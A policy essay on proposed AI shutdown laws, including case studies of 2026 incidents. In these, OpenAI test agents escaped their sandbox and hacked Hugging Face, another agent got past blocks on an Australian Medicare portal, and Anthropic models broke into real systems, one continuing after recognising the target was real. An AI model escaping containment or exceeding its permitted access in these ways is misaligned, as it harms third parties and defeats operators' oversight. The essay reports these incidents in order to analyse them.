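Lin accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers, but she held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth by giving the company no chance to respond first. The measures also went beyond section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national-security system. Anthropic's uncontradicted evidence showed that it cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the department has installed it. By August the government had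 conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued only that it could not trust the company. Techdirt's *Hegseth’s War On Anthropic Encounters The First Amendment* (2026) reports that in March the government's lawyer had pointed to Anthropic's "questioning" of how the military used its technology.

Section 4713 is broader, covering the risk that "any person", hostile or not, might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could qualify. The judges wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think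 the statute covered "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had stretched a law about hostile foreign actors to cover every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the department can exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, but Lin's injunction still blocks the wider measures.

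The two courts had much the same record but inferred different motives from it. Lin saw officials making an example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit majority thought that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the order and that its public advocacy had played no part. In March, Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had argued that refusing to take part in something is conduct, so punishing the refusal is not automatically punishment for speech. But it also argued that the insults from Trump and Hegseth came close to an admission that the company's opinions were part of the reason.

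A company claiming retaliation must show that its protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the government's action, as AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* explains. Anthropic had unusually good evidence because the officials had posted their grievances online. A more careful official with the same motive would have left little besides a memorandum about the model's reliability, making retaliation harder to prove.

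A shutdown law has to cover accidents, because an AI system may be dangerous even when nobody means any harm. Its drafter therefore cannot simply copy the narrower statute, whose word "adversary" helped Anthropic in San Francisco. Like section 4713, the law will apply based on what a system does, regardless of why, so the protection against abuse has to come from other provisions. The D.C. Circuit also held that the department's failure to follow the required procedures before the designation was harmless, because following them would not have changed Hegseth's decision. For a procedure to bind officials, the law should state what happens to an order issued without it.

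### Gemma and informal pressure

In autumn 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, questioned a Google executive at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing. Google's model Gemma had invented articles linking her and the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to child abuse, according to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025). When the executive explained that language models sometimes "hallucinate", or generate false information, she replied, "Well, then you need to shut it down." Jacob Mchangama, director of the research organisation The Future of Free Speech, writes that Google disabled consumer access the next day. *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint* (Whitwam, 2025) connects the withdrawal to a letter Blackburn published on 31 October, hours before Google's announcement.

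Google gave a different reason. Engadget's *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator* reports that the company said Gemma was a tool for developers and was never meant for factual questions from the public. Google removed the model from its AI Studio website to "prevent this confusion" but left it available to developers through the API. Gemma is an open-weight model, so the withdrawal did not affect existing copies. Senator Marsha Blackburn said the removal came after she had demanded it. Her office's statement of 3 November 2025, *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio*, accused Google of a long history of "targeting, censoring, and smearing conservatives".

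Mchangama argues that governments are learning to censor AI by pressing companies with regulation, threats and public shaming. He thinks the stakes are high because companies are building these models into search engines, email and word processors, where they will affect what billions of people can read. He cites the Dutch data protection authority, which warned before a national election in October 2025 that several chatbots were "unreliable and clearly biased" in their voting advice.

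Neither example is clear-cut. The Dutch authority told voters about a fault but ordered nothing. Blackburn had a real grievance, since a false accusation of a serious crime can be defamation, which American law does not protect. Still, no court had ruled on the statements, and she demanded that Google withdraw the whole model when a correction or a filter might have been enough. Nobody outside Google can tell whether it would have withdrawn Gemma without her intervention. This uncertainty is typical of informal pressure, because companies that give in have little reason to say so.

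### What free-speech law would require

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a Rhode Island commission's notices to book distributors amounted to unconstitutional censorship, even though the commission could not ban a book itself. The commission had named titles it considered unfit for young people and reminded the distributors that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited the distributors to ask what they had done in response.

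*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a regulator. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, then head of New York's financial regulator, had told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing certain violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case go ahead. An official may criticise speech and try to persuade a company to drop it, but may not coerce the company into suppressing it. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's wording, tone and authority over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

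Blackburn's demand would probably count as persuasion under this test. In *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023) a federal appeals court reached that conclusion about Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter to Amazon about a book on Covid-19, partly because a single senator has no power to punish a company on her own. Users who lose access face a further legal obstacle. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs could not sue over government pressure on social media because they could not trace particular restrictions to particular officials.

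An official's informal threats would carry more weight if the official also had the power to shut systems down. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, a company that disobeyed an order could owe up to $20 million a day, so a telephone call from the Secretary of Homeland Security might be enough to make it comply. The power would also make coercion easier to prove, because courts consider whether an official has authority over the company, but this helps only if the company is willing to sue. Drafters could require officials to use the formal procedure for every request to restrict a system, so that a private call like the one Anthropic described on 12 June would itself break the rules.

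If officials ordered a shutdown in writing because of the content or viewpoint of a model's answers, and courts treated those answers as protected speech, the government would have to show a compelling need and use the least restrictive means available. Governments rarely pass that test. Courts apply a less demanding test to orders given for reasons unrelated to content, as the Supreme Court did in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025).

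In that case the Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's US business or have the app barred from the country. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, so the law had to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Court found that the law met this test because it served to prevent China from collecting data on about 170 million American users. The government had also worried that China could secretly manipulate what users saw, but the Court concluded that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone.

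A government defending an AI shutdown would cite the Court's deference on national security in the TikTok case. But the Court called its ruling narrow, and the circumstances favoured the government. Congress had investigated TikTok, legislated about a foreign adversary and given the company about nine months to comply. None of these circumstances would apply if a single official suspended an American company's model within hours.

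Courts have not settled whether a model's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The argument for protecting it is that developers decide how a model should answer, much as an editor decides what to print, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about what to show as expressive. Whether output is speech may matter less than it seems, because people have a First Amendment right to receive information, whoever or whatever produces it, and the Florida judge allowed the company to assert its users' rights.

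### Can narrow wording keep content out?

Supporters of a shutdown power can reply that a power limited to physical or cyber harm is not a power over speech. They can cite *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which New York closed an adult bookshop because customers were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court found no First Amendment problem because the reason for the closure had nothing to do with books. Justice O'Connor agreed but added that the case would be different if a city used a nuisance law as a pretext to close a shop over the books it sold.

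The *AI Kill Switch Act* does not have this limit. The sponsor's draft of 13 July, in the bill now before the U.S. Congress, has no clause excluding speech, and several of its phrases could reach content:

- A covered incident includes unintended conduct by a system that causes $100 million in economic damage. A chatbot's false report that a bank was failing might do that.
- A loss-of-control scenario includes a system pursuing an unintended goal by disobeying its developer in "another high-stakes context", which the draft leaves undefined. An official could argue that an election is one.
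- The Secretary's power to suspend users over a service's terms also extends to a "use pattern". Those terms often prohibit lawful speech, such as insults or misinformation, so a private content rule could become the basis of a government order.

Any order must be proportionate to the incident, which would give a court something to work with, but proportionality limits the size of an order and does not rule out content as its ground. A tighter clause might read:

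> An order may rest only on death, bodily injury, physical damage, or unauthorised access to or disruption of a computer system, where the AI system causes or threatens that harm by its own actions or by giving technical assistance. It may not rest, even in part, on the viewpoint, accuracy, offensiveness or political effect of the system's output.

The words "in whole or in part" matter because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act forbids treating an American as a foreign agent "solely" because of activities the First Amendment protects, and an official can get round "solely" by adding a second reason.

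The clause mentions technical assistance because a drafter cannot exclude all output. Instructions for making a pathogen are text, and so was the exploit code that Fable 5 wrote. A federal appeals court faced a similar problem in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about a program that broke DVD copy protection. It held that the program was speech but that the government could regulate what the code did when someone ran it. That distinction works fairly well for exploit code but less well for a model's explanation of how a known attack succeeded, which a defender, a journalist and a criminal might all want to read.

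Even this wording would not stop a determined official. Suppose he dislikes a model's answers about an election and wants it offline before the vote. Testers find a real jailbreak, as they can with most models, and he cites it in an order suspending the whole system. The order is accurate and discusses only cyber harm, but it also removes the election answers he dislikes.

The wording does force him to rely on a fault that others can check. Leaving alone rival models with the same fault would be evidence of pretext, as would his earlier remarks about the company or an order much wider than the fault requires. Lin relied on such evidence when she noted that officials kept negotiating with a company they had called an unacceptable risk. Selective treatment does not prove pretext, however. The June order's focus on Anthropic alone could reflect a political motive, or officials acting on the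 only report they had.

Limiting the scope of a shutdown would make a jailbreak less useful as a pretext for censorship. If the law let an official disable only the function the jailbreak exposes, such as writing exploit code, the model would still answer questions about an election.

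## How governments come to act too late

Safeguards against misuse of shutdown powers take time, and some harms are over before any official hears of them. Someone has to notice the harm and report it to the authorities, an official has to decide what to do, and the company has to carry out the decision. A shutdown law mainly speeds up the decision, because it settles in advance who may act and on what grounds. In the AI incidents of 2026, most of the delay was in noticing the harm and reporting it.

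### What delay does to an order

Under the rule p × r × H > C, an order is worth giving only if it prevents enough of the harm, and delay reduces r, the share it prevents. Suppose the harm builds up evenly over a period T and then ends by itself. If noticing takes time n, telling the authorities t, deciding d and carrying out the decision c, then

r = 1 − (n + t + d + c)/T,

or zero if the total delay is longer than T.

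In a hypothetical attack that lasts 48 hours and does harm at a constant rate, the company needs 24 hours to notice the attack and 6 to report it, an official needs 12 to decide, and the company needs 3 more to stop the system. The system stops after 45 hours, which prevents about 6 per cent of the harm. If the official decides twice as fast, the share rises to 19 per cent. If the company notices twice as fast, it rises to 31 per cent. Real harm rarely builds up evenly, but a quick decision can never prevent the harm done before the official knew of the attack.

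### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack computer systems, and it had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The models ran as agents in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face later dated the start of the hacking to 9 July, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026).

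In late June and early July, OpenAI noticed a problem but misjudged how serious it was. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and the staff on call traced it to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. They took the server offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way onto the internet.

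OpenAI then missed the attack itself. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it two days later, according to a Wall Street Journal account in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had reported the attack to law enforcement and did not know whose model was behind it. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about agents breaking into more of its own systems. It contacted Hugging Face on 20 July while investigating, and the two companies found that they were looking at the same credentials. OpenAI stopped the tests that day and told the public on 21 July.

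A shutdown power would not have helped during the attack. The authorities knew by 16 July that an AI system had broken into Hugging Face, but they had nobody to send an order to. Hugging Face could not tell them whether the attacker was using a hosted model or an open-weight one.

An official might have made a difference between 5 and 7 July if OpenAI had been required to report the compromised server and keep the tests off until someone outside the company agreed to restart them. But the damage OpenAI knew of then was mostly to its own equipment, and an official might have accepted the repairs, as OpenAI did.

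An order issued after 20 July could have been used to check that the stop was complete. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work with the research model mainly responsible and closely related models, but on 29 July they found another version still in use. The company says it is developing tools to find and halt such tests across all its systems. A law requiring it to have those tools beforehand would probably have saved more time than an order.

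### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, US time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test got past blocks on a statistics website run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent read public and non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

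Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces the delay day by day, using documents released in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff first saw the email 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline. The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

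OpenAI therefore took up to 55 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to report it. OpenAI said it spent the time after the discovery "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it should have reported the breach sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived.

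By 10 September, a shutdown order would have had nothing to stop at the portal, because OpenAI had found no sign of continuing access. Services Australia already had the power to take its own website offline, yet it took more than five days to do so after the email arrived. An order might have been useful in August if the same model was still running and reaching other sites. That was a real possibility, since OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. But an official would first have had to know about the breach, which is why the Australian government is considering compulsory incident reports.

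### Anthropic's test incidents

Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during security tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, a testing contractor. Because of it, the test machines were connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models that they had no access. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained passwords and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. It continued after stating in its written reasoning that the target was real.

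Anthropic found the three incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted it to look. It began reviewing 141,006 past test runs on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had identified the incidents by 24 July. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic's account does not mention notifying a government.

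It took about three months to notice the problem, and less than a day to decide to stop and do so. An official with the power to order a shutdown could hardly have acted faster once the problem was noticed, and had nothing to act on before then. In one of the incidents, a malicious software package was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 computers before the download site's automatic security removed it. Even an official who knew about the package immediately would have struggled to act within that hour.

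| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 11–13 July | 18 June | From April |
| Developer links its model to the harm | 20 July | By 12 August | 23–24 July |
| Authorities hear | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 10 September, from OpenAI | No notice mentioned |
| Decision to stop | 20 July, by OpenAI | 15 September, by Services Australia | 23 July, by Anthropic |
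| Stop complete | 29 July | 15 September | 23 July |

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began the review that uncovered the Medicare breach, and Anthropic began its own review because of OpenAI's public disclosure. If Hugging Face had not detected the intrusion, the other incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer. Reporting one incident promptly can therefore help other companies notice their own problems sooner, which an order addressed to a single company cannot do.

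### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators already have the shutdown power that legislators are debating for AI, and they hear about crashes immediately. They still acted late on the Boeing 737 MAX because they were slow to decide.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor reading had triggered flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. On 7 November the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault, while Boeing worked on new software. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the agency let it keep flying. On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, the same software contributed to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737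 MAX, which killed 157. The public learned of the estimate when the House Transportation Committee released it in December 2019.

The estimate is less damning than it looks, because it covered several decades and a planned fleet of about 4,800 aircraft. Fewer than 400 were in service by March 2019. Spread over 45 years, 15 crashes would mean one every three years for the full fleet. Scaled down to the aircraft then flying, that rate gives about a 1 per cent chance of another crash in those 132 days. An official who trusted that figure could reasonably have decided to wait for the new software.

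That trust was misplaced. The 737 MAX had entered service only 17 months before the Lion Air crash, with far fewer aircraft, and at the estimated rate a crash so early would have been very unlikely. The first crash was therefore evidence that the true risk was higher. A regulator deciding on an AI system would make the equivalent mistake if it relied on a developer's low estimate of the risk of a failure that had already happened once.

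After the second crash, governments grounded the aircraft in this order:

- **11 March:** China, followed the same day by Indonesia.
- **12 March:** Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom, the European Union and India, among others.
- **13 March:** Canada, and then the United States.

On 12 March the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said that its review had found "no systemic performance issues" and no basis for grounding the aircraft. A day later the agency grounded it, citing evidence from the crash site and refined satellite data that linked the two accidents. The countries that grounded it first had no better evidence than the FAA, but they did not wait for proof of a common cause. China acted even though its airlines flew more of these aircraft than any other country's.

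No 737 MAX crashed during those two days, so the FAA did no direct harm by grounding the aircraft later than other regulators. The important delay was between the December estimate and the March crash. The FAA had clear authority to ground the aircraft throughout that period, which shows that legal power alone does not ensure that a regulator acts in time.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Some harms develop too quickly for any official to decide in time. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American trading firm, began flooding stock exchanges with unintended orders. Its staff had installed new trading software on only seven of its eight servers, and old code on the eighth went wrong. According to an October 2013 order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, the firm made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

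Knight had a warning too. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to repair the software while it was still placing orders. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse.

If the losses had built up evenly, a stop after 10 minutes would have prevented more than three-quarters of them. Only Knight, or an exchange that spotted the pattern, could have acted that quickly, so a regulator has to act beforehand. A rule already required brokers like Knight to have automatic controls that block erroneous orders, and the SEC fined the firm $12 million for breaking it. The rule did not prevent the loss because no one had made sure that Knight's controls worked. The same would be true of a law that required AI companies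 to have a shutdown mechanism but did not require anyone to test it.

### Why officials hesitate

Uncertain evidence is the most defensible reason to wait. The FAA wanted data linking the two crashes. Services Australia's staff began checking OpenAI's claim on the Monday after they first saw the email, and confirmed the next day that the flaw was real. Public inboxes attract hoaxes, so some checking was sensible. But the same checks would take just as long in an emergency, and they would delay any action unless the law let an official take a temporary step that would do little harm in the meantime.

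The harm from acting is also easier to see than the harm from waiting. When an official suspends a widely used system, customers complain that day and the company can put a figure on its losses. If the order prevents a disaster, nobody can point to the people it saved. Economists have long described the opposite bias in drug approval, where regulators get the blame for approving a dangerous drug but rarely for delaying a useful one. The biases differ because a new drug stays off the market until an official approves it, whereas an AI system that is already running keeps running until an official intervenes.

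Officials often depend on the company for the facts. The FAA had delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing employees. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the alerts of 27 June and 5 July and the decision to resume testing. OpenAI disclosed those events itself, but it did not ask METR and Redwood to judge the choices that matter most for a study of delay.

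A company also has reasons to wait before it reports. Early facts may be wrong, and an admission invites lawsuits and regulation. Kwon's explanation for the Medicare delay, that OpenAI wanted to understand more first, may be sincere, but the government was still told late.

Finally, officials may need the system they would be switching off. The National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model when the June order cut off the agency's access. The Pentagon has agreements with Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and others as part of its plan to become an "AI-first" force, according to the news report *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

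Defenders may also need AI during an attack. Hugging Face used AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, which took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data, so it ran an open-weight Chinese model on its own computers. A broad shutdown during a similar attack could leave a less prepared victim without that help. This risk is a good reason to keep a shutdown order narrow, but officials can also use it as an excuse not to issue one at all.

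### Did companies manage without an order?

Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the *AI Kill Switch Act*, argued on 6 August that the incidents made his bill urgent (the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). A sceptic can reply that they show the bill is not urgent, because Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic stopped their own tests, all without needing a government order. Anthropic suspended its whole programme of cybersecurity tests within a day, a faster and broader response than most regulators would have managed.

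The reply is right about the later stops. Once the two developers understood what had happened, they were able and willing to act, so an official with the power to order a shutdown would have added little. Their reputations were at stake, and the tests they stopped were internal, so no paying customer lost a service.

It is less convincing about the harm itself. The victim contained the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI was not watching, and Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI. Nobody contained the Medicare breach, which was over long before anyone knew about it. In one of the Anthropic incidents, the model broke off the attack after finding evidence that its target was real. But Opus 4.7 found similar evidence and carried on, so it would be unwise to count on models stopping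 themselves.

The known incidents are also a biased sample, because they are the ones that companies found and chose to disclose. We can learn little from them about a company that hides an incident or refuses to stop. In none of them did a developer want to keep a profitable public model running against an official's advice. The closest case to a disagreement over danger occurred inside OpenAI on 27 June, when the staff on call saw the warning and let the test continue.

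Lieu's argument does not follow from the incidents either. He described his bill as a way to shut down a model that turns out to be dangerous after its developer has completed it. All of these incidents happened in companies' internal tests, some with models that were never meant for release. A power limited to released models would not have applied to them, and whether Lieu's bill does depends on how it defines a covered incident. His co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, had introduced a separate incident-reporting bill in late June, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*. Judging by these cases, Moran's bill addresses the longer part of the delay.

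## Choosing who may give the order

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that the lawmakers who propose kill switches have left it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what would shut off and when that would be justified. They also cite a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development.

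In June the power fell to the Commerce Secretary because he runs the export-control system. In Rozenshtein's view of that episode, as summarized in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent legal framework for using it. Someone drafting a new law can choose the holder deliberately. The choice depends on five things, and no candidate does well on all of them: how quickly the holder can decide, how well it understands the system, how far politicians can influence it, whether it has a stake in the outcome, and who can hold it to account for a mistake.

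### The company alone

At present the developer usually decides whether to shut down an AI system. It can act within minutes, and it knows the system better than anyone else. But it loses revenue when a public model goes offline, and its managers answer to shareholders. People harmed by the system can at best sue afterwards.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues for leaving the decision with the companies in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He accepts that companies may sometimes need to shut down their own systems, but thinks it "very unlikely" that a government could use such a law fast enough to stop a cyber intrusion. During the July attack on Hugging Face, no official knew whose model to stop, which supports his view.

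Thierer also worries that a mandate would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". Companies would meet the government's standard and stop there, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. Companies can compete on safety when customers care about it and can judge it, but shutdown tools mostly protect people other than the customer. Hugging Face suffered from OpenAI's poor control of its tests, and someone choosing between two chatbots has little reason to pay extra to protect Hugging Face. In July OpenAI had no reliable way to find every running copy of the model it wanted to stop, so competition had not produced even the baseline. Thierer's argument also applies only to the duty to maintain a switch, not to the power to give orders.

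He compares AI with commercial drones, which he says American rules held back for years while China came to dominate the market. The comparison fits a licensing system better than a shutdown power. American drone operators had to wait for permission to fly, whereas under H.R. 9917 a company could release a model without permission.

His warning about abuse is stronger. He calls a government switch over any communications technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if officials misuse it. According to Reason, supporters of a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" abandoned it, partly because central control might threaten speech and create a single point of failure. This is a good argument against giving the power to one politician, but giving it to an independent holder would address much of the concern.

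### A minister or department head

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a draft bill before the U.S. Congress, would have the Secretary of Homeland Security act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the department's civilian cyber-defence agency. Before giving an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, but could go ahead even if both objected. The bill sets no time limit for the consultation and makes no exception for an official who can't be reached, so a careful lawyer might delay an urgent order until both had replied.

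A single Secretary can decide within hours. CISA's staff know how attackers move through networks, which would help with an incident like the one at Hugging Face. They have less experience of how models behave, which is the speciality of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Secretary could pass on the centre's findings during the consultation, but the bill does not require this.

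The main weakness is a lack of political independence, because the president can dismiss the Secretary and both officials consulted. In February, President Trump told every federal agency, including the Department of Homeland Security, to stop using Anthropic's products. With a shutdown power, the department's Secretary could also have stopped Anthropic from serving customers outside the federal government.

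The government is also a customer of AI companies. The New Republic's *Who's Deciding Where the Bombs Drop in Iran?* notes that "any lawful use", the phrase Anthropic refused to accept from the Pentagon, comes from no statute, executive order or treaty. It was a term in a contract negotiation. A department that can shut down a supplier's systems has a powerful threat to use in such a negotiation. Officials who depend on the product, however, can be slow to shut it down. Giving the power to Homeland Security keeps it away from the Pentagon's contract negotiators, but both departments answer to the same president, and some of the intelligence agencies that inform the Director's advice use the models themselves.

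H.R. 9917 would give several other jobs to the same office. The Secretary could issue subpoenas, investigate a company, decide whether it had broken the law and fine it. The Secretary would also hear a company's first request to reconsider an order, and would update the definitions of the covered companies and systems every year. An official who wanted to act against a particular company could try to change the definition first, though a court could strike down a rule that went beyond the statute.

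A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would give the power to the Secretary of Commerce. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary could issue an "emergency order" suspending or restricting the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Commerce has the model testers, and the power over internal use would cover the kind of testing that went wrong in 2026. But Commerce also promotes American exports, which gives it a reason to be lenient with companies that sell abroad. If Congress passed both bills as written, two secretaries could give one company different orders at the same time, so a drafter should name a single lead.

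### Which companies H.R. 9917 covers

H.R. 9917 applies two financial tests. The computing power used to develop the system must cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. The company that offers the system to others, together with its affiliates, must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

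Other laws and proposals measure computation directly. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The cost of that much computation depends on the hardware. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour. Then

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours,

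which costs about $17 million. On these assumptions the threshold in H.R. 9917 is nearly six times as high as the European one. It also moves. If the price of computing halves, a model needs twice as much computation to qualify, and an existing model can drop out of the law although it is as dangerous as before.

A more serious problem is that the revenue test is ambiguous. The company must earn the $500 million "from such technology", which could mean all its large models together or one particular model. On the narrow reading, no order could have covered Fable 5 before 2027, because Anthropic released it in June 2026 and so earned nothing from it in 2025. Officials know least about new models, so it would be perverse to exempt a model for most of its first year. Replacing "such technology" with "any covered technology" would remove the ambiguity.

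The same words also determine whether the bill covers unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties, which would leave out the model OpenAI was testing in July. On a wider reading, the bill would cover OpenAI's unreleased models because the company sells other large models. The exclusion for structured testing might still exempt them.

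Under either reading, the revenue test leaves out a start-up that has trained a powerful model but earned little from it. A developer that gives away its model's weights may also earn too little to be covered. The threshold spares small firms the cost of compliance, but a company's sales are a poor measure of the harm its model could do.

### The prospects in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July. On 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. Otherwise the bill lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In the Senate, an attempt to fast-track a separate proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, has failed.

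Lieu's position will be stronger next year. On 18 November, House Democrats elected him caucus chair, the fourth-highest post in their leadership. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for laws on frontier models, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

Congress may also decide whether states can have their own shutdown power. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Those subjects don't obviously include a shutdown order, but an order is hard to justify without the information that such rules produce. On 19 November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a version that would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Lieu also wants federal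 rules to be a minimum. States with this power could act when the federal government fails to, but a company that can't separate users by location might have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere.

### The British amendment

The UK has no law specific to AI, according to the House of Lords Library, and existing regulators deal with AI where it is used. Members of both Houses have tried to add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel's amendment in the Commons, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026), would give the power to the Secretary of State. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that the minister could shut down data centres and computer systems if an AI system threatened a large-scale emergency. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones tabled a similar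 amendment in the Lords in September, arguing that ministers "currently lack clear statutory power" to order an emergency shutdown.

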